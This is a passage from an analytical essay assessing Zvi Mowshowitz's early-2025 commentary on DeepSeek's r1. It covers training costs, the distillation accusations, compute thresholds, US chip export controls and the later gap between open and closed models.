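At the slowest rate, v3 was well ahead of the trend. At Amodei's rate, it was a little ahead if the gap was 7 months and a little behind if it was 10. At the fastest rate, it was behind in both cases. The later research therefore supports Amodei's side, but the result depends just as much on what Sonnet cost to train. With Amodei's own factors and a gap of a year, v3 was ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million, which "a few" tens of millions could mean.

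Only Anthropic knows what Sonnet cost to train, and Amodei had reasons to play v3 down. His company competes with DeepSeek and needs investors to believe that expensive training runs are worth paying for, and he wanted tighter export controls. But the researcher Aran Komatsuzaki, who had separately estimated Sonnet's training cost, said that Amodei's range matched his estimate remarkably well. By contrast, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that v3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. For that to be true, Sonnet would have to have cost $280 million.

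Mowshowitz wrote that he was "largely inclined to agree" with Amodei. He thought American laboratories could match DeepSeek's efficiency if they wanted to, and agreed that v3 was a bigger technical achievement than r1. I would add that DeepSeek could be on trend and still have done excellent work. Costs fall by a factor of 4 a year because engineers keep finding savings like DeepSeek's.

### A reasoning model for $450

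Mowshowitz cited Sky-T1, from a team at the University of California, Berkeley, to show how cheaply reasoning could be added to an existing model. He wrote in *Don't Panic* that the team had used DeepSeek's techniques two weeks after r1, starting from a model called QwQ, and had spent $450.

He was right about the price but wrong about most of the rest. *Sky-T1*, the NovaSky team's own announcement, gives its date as 9 January 2025, 11 days before DeepSeek released r1, and does not mention DeepSeek. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without special reasoning training, and used QwQ, an open reasoning model, to write the training examples. It threw out QwQ's wrong answers, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini tidy up the rest, and trained the Qwen model to imitate about 17,000 of them. This is distillation, and it involved none of the reinforcement learning that produced r1-Zero.

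It worked well in some areas. On the 2024 AIME, the model's score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, slightly above o1-preview's 40% but below the 50% scored by QwQ, its teacher model. On graduate-level science questions, it reached 56.8%, far behind o1-preview's 75.2%.

The $450 also covers only the final run, which took 19 hours on eight H100s. It leaves out the computing QwQ needed to write the examples, and several failed attempts in which NovaSky tried smaller models, which tended to repeat themselves, and a mix of training problems that made the model worse at mathematics. Most importantly, it leaves out the cost of building QwQ. Mowshowitz's general point still holds, since a passable reasoning model is clearly cheap to make once a good one is available to copy. For a developer that has a base model as good as v3 but no reasoning model to copy, r1's $294,000 is a better guide.

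### Scaling and compute thresholds

Karen Hao, a journalist who covers AI, saw r1 as evidence against scaling, the strategy of improving models by training them with ever more computing power. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that if DeepSeek's methods could do this much with $5.6 million, they would do more with $56 million or $560 million, and the better model would be worth the money.

Amodei illustrated the same point with hypothetical numbers. Suppose a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. An idea that halves the cost lets a company solve 40% for $5 million, or 60% for $50 million. Because the stronger model is so much more valuable, companies put the savings into a bigger training run. He expected the same with reinforcement learning for reasoning, where spending was still so small that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought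 huge gains. Several companies could therefore build good reasoning models for now, but he thought this would end as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

DeepSeek's own results fit this view. v3 needed about as much computing as the standard formulas predict for a model of its kind, and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* concludes from this that its design does not evade earlier scaling laws. But Hao had a point about how much progress comes from better methods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. He also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because researchers need a lot of chips to find and test better methods.

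The same evidence weakens the case for laws that use computing to decide which models to regulate. Mowshowitz thought such thresholds could still work after r1. They are easy to apply before anyone knows what a model can do, and if the most capable models always take the most computing, a threshold will cover the first dangerous one. But v3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general model poses systemic risk above 10^25, and California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10^26. v3 used less than a third of the first threshold and less than a thirtieth of the second, and r1's extra training hardly changes those fractions.

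Scaling has held up since r1, but a fixed training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations now misses some of the models it was meant to catch. According to Kaplan's essay, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. This weakens the argument, available to defenders of the thresholds in January 2025, that r1 was a follower and that the thresholds had caught or would catch the leaders.

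### The distillation dispute

Within days of the selloff, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence", and Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, said DeepSeek had stolen American technology. The investor Vinod Khosla said one of his start-ups had found that r1 made the same mistakes as o1.

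Mowshowitz didn't take the charge very seriously. He replied to Khosla that similar models trained in similar ways will often make similar mistakes. He thought DeepSeek had probably broken the terms of service, but that this was almost certainly not theft in the sense its accusers implied, and that nobody could prevent it anyway. He called r1 a "fast follow", meaning that DeepSeek had reproduced what OpenAI had already shown to be possible. He thought v3 was the impressive result and was not a distillation.

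One of his reasons, that we know how DeepSeek trained the models "because they told us", was weak, and he gave it days after mocking the idea that an AI company would never lie. A better reason is that OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought. DeepSeek could have collected o1's answers through ordinary access, but not the long written reasoning it would have needed to train r1 by imitation.

DeepSeek answered the charge during *Nature*'s peer review of its r1 paper. It told the referees that r1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* adds that v3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include this material on purpose. So v3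 may have picked up something from OpenAI indirectly, as nearly any model trained on the recent web would.

DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders can't check this directly. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as one could expect from any publication. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure. The strongest evidence on r1 is that other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's recipe, and their results suggested to him that it works well enough without OpenAI's examples. r1-Zero, which had no examples of reasoning to imitate, was also nearly as good as r1 at mathematics.

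The evidence that DeepSeek trained on other companies' outputs is stronger for its later models. When r1-0528 came out in May 2025, the developer Sam Paech compared its word choice with that of other models and suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Similar wording is weak evidence, since models can also pick up wording from text on the web, but a sudden change from one company's style to another's is harder to explain that way.

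Anthropic made a much more specific accusation in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, and said that in some of them DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. Anthropic is a competitor, but it could see the traffic on its own service, so its accusation is better evidence than a resemblance in style.

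If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek was willing to distil a rival's model when it could, which makes OpenAI's original suspicion more believable. But it doesn't show that r1 depended on distillation. DeepSeek finished r1 long before the events in Anthropic's report, and the laboratories that repeated its method got strong reasoning from reinforcement learning alone.

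## Export controls, the race with China and DeepSeek's later models

Mowshowitz argued that r1 did not make export controls useless. Many people concluded in January 2025 that there was little point in restricting China's supply of chips if anyone could build a model like r1 for $5.6 million, but he thought they had misread the cost. He made the argument in reply to the journalist Kevin Roose, who had joked that DeepSeek built r1 with $47 and a refurbished Chromebook.

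### Why r1 did not show that the controls had failed

DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips. The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia could still sell the H800 there legally until the government tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek's results with H800s are therefore weak evidence of what a Chinese company could do without them.

Mowshowitz quoted the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who said the controls were barely one chip generation old and would only really start to bind in 2025 and 2026. Hammond added that reasoning models made chips more important, because developers generate huge amounts of text to train them. Mowshowitz agreed that DeepSeek would find it harder to get the next generations of chips and risked falling "rather far behind". Even Dean Ball, a policy writer sceptical of export controls, said r1 was no sign that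 they were failing.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, had already said that the company's constraint was access to chips. His statement is fairly good evidence that the controls mattered, because a company that wanted Washington to drop them would do better to call them pointless. Amodei went further in his essay and argued that DeepSeek showed the controls were working. He thought the company had assembled a mix of weaker chips, older chips and probably some smuggled ones because it couldn't just buy the best. Mowshowitz agreed, and supported Amodei's call to ban the H20 too.

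### The case for selling China chips

One argument against the export controls is that a shortage of chips made DeepSeek efficient, so the controls had made it a stronger competitor. Mowshowitz had agreed in his review of v3 that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient. But DeepSeek published its methods, and American laboratories could apply them to many more chips, so its efficiency would not put it ahead of them.

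The other part of the case against export controls is that they push China to build its own chips, so America loses both sales and influence. Mowshowitz replied that China was already doing this as fast as it could and wouldn't slow down if America sold it more chips. He thought America should have kept every chip it sold to China.

He also distrusted the people making these arguments, remarking that those who wanted to drop the controls were mostly those who would do the importing and exporting. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who had helped spread Emanuel's essay, proposed letting China buy chips for running models but not for training them, and admitted a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz objected that chips sold for one purpose can to a fair degree be used for the other. Nvidia had the most to gain from open trade. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still arguing in April 2026 that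 giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to America, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

But supporters of the controls had interests as well, Amodei among them.

### Two opposite mistakes

Mowshowitz feared that America would make one of two mistakes. The first was a repeat of the "missile gap", the false belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had many more missiles than the United States. He thought a similar panic about DeepSeek could start a rush to build AI more capable than people, with no plan for keeping control of it. The second was surrender, which to him meant dropping the export controls and perhaps publishing the weights of America's strongest models.

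He was more worried about the first, and already saw signs of it. Trump said DeepSeek was a wake-up call. Sacks said that r1 proved Trump right to have revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China in both directions, along with American research there. Mowshowitz asked how imports and exports could both be a problem. He preferred to let more skilled engineers immigrate, so that the next DeepSeek's staff might work in America.

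This is why Mowshowitz objected to Amodei's essay even though he agreed with the policy it proposed. Amodei argued that if China gets millions of chips, both countries will have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If China doesn't get them, only America and its allies will have such AI, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

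Mowshowitz read this as an implicit call to race towards AI that improves itself, and found it "deeply disappointing" from a company founded to make AI safe. He also doubted that the world would divide so neatly into two sides, since several American companies were competing and might not act together. Nathan Labenz, who hosts an AI podcast, counted 24 uses of the word "control" in the essay. All 24 were about exports, and the essay did not use the words "safety" or "alignment".

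A reasonable defence of Amodei's policy is that export controls slow China down without requiring America to speed up, and a country with a long lead can use some of it to work on safety. But going by Labenz's count, Amodei didn't make that argument in this essay. He wrote about using the lead to gain a lasting advantage, so Mowshowitz's criticism of the rhetoric seems fair.

In his December 2025 post *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, Mowshowitz looked back at the episode and wrote that politicians had indeed used DeepSeek to argue that America must race or lose to China, whatever else it had to sacrifice.

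### What happened to the chip rules

Mowshowitz worried much less about surrender, because he expected the people in charge to understand how foolish it would be. He wrote on 27 January that being impressed by China would certainly not lead Trump to let it buy American chips. Later that week, he said the reports about limits on the H20 strongly suggested that the "diffusion rule" would survive. This rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days, capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import, partly to stop China getting them through third countries.

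The diffusion rule didn't survive. The Commerce Department announced its repeal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped the sales. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. Apart from that payment, the reversal only restored what had been legal when Mowshowitz made his forecast. Trump went further in December, when he said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip that Nvidia had not weakened to fit any export rule.

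Mowshowitz was plainly wrong about this. Being impressed by DeepSeek probably wasn't Trump's reason for the decision, since he announced it after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. But the DeepSeek episode did help the case for selling American technology abroad. In his December post, Mowshowitz complained that people were still using a "phantom" combination of DeepSeek's models and Huawei's chips to scare Americans into thinking other countries would build on Chinese technology if America didn't sell them its own.

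The government changed the licensing rules in January 2026, but few chips were exported at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had nevertheless pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

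Beijing was now the main obstacle to H200 imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside mainland China. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

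Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of these chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, told investors without giving a reason that Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. The US government had issued new export rules the day before. It has also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in other countries, which the older rules allowed, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

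By December 2026 America had formally loosened its rule on the H200, but China was getting few of the chips. Beijing had turned them away to depend less on America, even though Chinese companies badly wanted them. This supports Mowshowitz's view that selling chips to China wouldn't stop it from building its own. A critic of the controls could answer that they made Beijing fear that dependence in the first place. That may be true, but selling H200s now can't undo that fear.

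### DeepSeek after r1

On 27 January, Mowshowitz wrote that he fully expected DeepSeek to release v4 and r2 during 2025, and thought they would easily beat v3 and r1 and probably every other model then available. He also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to be far beyond January's models by the end of the year, starting with OpenAI's o3-mini in a week or two.

OpenAI released o3-mini four days after the selloff. In his post on r1-0528, Mowshowitz wrote that within two weeks of r1's moment of fame, it was very clear that American labs were still ahead.

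That update to r1, in May 2025, was better than the original but still trailed leading American models. The research group Epoch AI found that it scored 76% on graduate-level science questions, up from r1's 72%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84%. On a mock version of the AIME, it scored 66%, up from 53%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 84%. It solved only 33% of a set of real software tasks. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, estimated from Epoch's results that American models had reached the same scores about five months earlier in science, four in mathematics and eleven in software.

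Mowshowitz saw r2, not r1-0528, as the test of his views. He thought r2 would show how far behind DeepSeek was and how much its shortage of chips mattered. If r2 was only a little better than r1, he would count that as strong evidence that the panic had been an overreaction. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expected to learn less from r2 because DeepSeek would probably build it on a base model much like v3.

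DeepSeek never released a model called r2. In August 2025 it released v3.1, which attracted little attention. v3.1 can answer with or without a long chain of thought, so there was less need for a separate line of reasoning models. Mowshowitz had said in January that merging reasoning and non-reasoning models would make sense.

ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) relays reports from the Chinese news site 36Kr that DeepSeek suffered a serious training failure in mid-2025, while it was trying to move its training from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. People inside the company disagreed about what to do. ChinaTalk thinks pressure to prove the worth of Chinese chips probably led to the failed run and delayed v4 by months.

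DeepSeek ended 2025 with v3.2. Its new attention mechanism (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones) made long texts much cheaper to process. A variant called Speciale reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. On one independent test, Speciale scored much higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and cost $3 to run, compared with $35 for Sonnet. But Speciale was very slow, because it produced only 30 to 40 tokens a second and needed an average of 47,000 tokens per answer.

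Mowshowitz called v3.2 DeepSeek's first noteworthy model since r1, but not a frontier one. He had asked readers for their experiences with it and got almost no replies. He was angrier about its safety, because DeepSeek had published the weights but its paper reported no safety testing and didn't explain the omission.

DeepSeek released v4 in April 2026, nearly four months after Mowshowitz's forecast period ended. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, thought it was the largest open-weights model. It was good, but it did not repeat r1's success. DeepSeek's own paper put it three to six months behind the best closed models, and ChinaTalk thought the gap felt bigger. Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) says it wasn't clear that v4 beat its best Chinese rivals. This time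 Nvidia's shares rose, gaining more than 4% on the day of the release, as Weijin (2026) noted in *DeepSeek-V4*.

Both sides of the export-control argument can find support in v4. DeepSeek designed it to run well on Chinese chips and wrote much of its low-level code to end its dependence on Nvidia's CUDA, a shift that critics of the controls had predicted. But DeepSeek still trained v4 on Nvidia chips, and told customers it could serve only a limited number of requests until Huawei delivered more hardware. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its new chips in 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that American chip production matches this in about a week, after adjusting for quality.

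A shortage of chips can't fully explain DeepSeek's decline, though, because its Chinese competitors faced the same controls and some overtook it. ChinaTalk also blames Liang's decision to concentrate on research after r1 instead of building a profitable business, which left DeepSeek short of money and led many of its best people to leave. DeepSeek has kept updating v4, with a new V4-Flash in July and a new V4-Pro in August. But *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of the most important open models, and the last DeepSeek entry is r1.

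### Meta and the Chinese government

Mowshowitz thought Meta was the one company that should panic. Its strategy was to lead in open models, and DeepSeek had just taken that lead on a tiny fraction of Meta's budget. An anonymous post, apparently by a Meta employee, said that v3 already beat the unreleased Llama 4 and that engineers were frantically analyzing DeepSeek's work. The Information reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms". Mowshowitz wrote that Meta should fire its entire generative AI team if they weren't in panic mode. He suggested that Meta use DeepSeek's methods with a thousand times as much computing power.

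Mowshowitz was right that Meta was in trouble. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception. In June it invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI group. Wang had been among those who said in January that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s. Lambert's timeline has no Meta model after Llama 3.1, from July 2024.

Mowshowitz's forecast that the Chinese Communist Party could not accept DeepSeek's plans for long has not come true so far. DeepSeek had said it wanted to build AI as capable as people at most tasks and publish the weights. Mowshowitz thought this would be unacceptable to the party because it wants to stay in control, and nobody can control a model that anyone can download. Users who ran r1 themselves had already found that it freely discussed forbidden subjects that DeepSeek's website censored. Joshua Achiam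 of OpenAI predicted that China would have to choose between censorship and its AI industry in ten years. Mowshowitz answered that it had two years if it was lucky, and probably less.

He also doubted DeepSeek's commitment to staying open. Liang had told an interviewer that DeepSeek would not go closed, because having a strong technical ecosystem "first" was more important. Mowshowitz took the word "first" to mean that Liang might change his mind once he had the ecosystem. He asked r1 to translate the Chinese original, but r1's answer, that Liang meant a long-term commitment, did not persuade him.

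The two years end in January 2027. DeepSeek published v4's weights under a licence that allows almost any use, and did the same with the August update. The Chinese government has not stopped these releases, and Mowshowitz wrote in December 2025 that Beijing was promoting DeepSeek's models abroad, especially in poorer countries. Some other Chinese companies have started to keep their best models closed, but ChinaTalk attributes this to their need for revenue. The conflict Mowshowitz described could still come if open models become dangerous enough to worry the Party, but he was much too sure that it would come soon.

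### How far behind was China?

In December 2025 Mowshowitz wrote, without showing a calculation, that DeepSeek had "always been behind by many months, likely about eight". That looks about right for v3, which came out seven months after GPT-4o. On a SemiAnalysis score combining four benchmarks, v3 got 94.1 and GPT-4o got 95.5. r1 was less far behind in reasoning, since it matched o1-preview four months after that model's release.

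Researchers have since measured the gap more carefully, but they compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap because the best open models are Chinese. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry, an Epoch AI researcher, looked only at hacking and related skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a given score and an open one matching it.

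| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, December 2025 | DeepSeek with American laboratories, by overall judgement | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open models with best closed ones, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models, cyber skills only | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with closed models, general ability | 93 days |

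These numbers measure different things, so the table doesn't show that China's lag fell from eight months to three. The estimated lag also depends heavily on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models may therefore look better on public tests than they are in use, which was also Mowshowitz's complaint about v3.2.

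All these estimates also compare released models. Amodei confirmed in his essay that Anthropic already had reasoning models in January 2025 but hadn't released one, while DeepSeek published r1 as soon as it could. A company can also match an old result much faster than it could have produced it first. In June 2025, Mowshowitz suggested that DeepSeek might be four to eight months behind in what it released and more than twelve months behind in its ability to push the frontier, especially if it relied on distillation.

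Hammond's forecast that the controls would start to widen the gap in 2025 and 2026 has been only half right. The gap was smallest around the release of r1, according to *How far behind are open models?*, and DeepSeek wrote in its v3.2 paper that open models had been falling further behind since then. But in the figures for 2026, although DeepSeek fell behind, as Mowshowitz had warned, two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, stayed within months of the leaders.

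That isn't a clean test of the controls, because China kept getting restricted chips. ChinaTalk writes that other Chinese laboratories relied on smuggled chips and on Nvidia hardware rented abroad. *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese contracts, plans and company documents and found projects worth $3.2 billion built around restricted Nvidia chips. The total includes buildings and projects still at the planning stage, so it doesn't measure how many chips got through. But it shows that Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips four years after the controls began, even though Huawei's were on sale.
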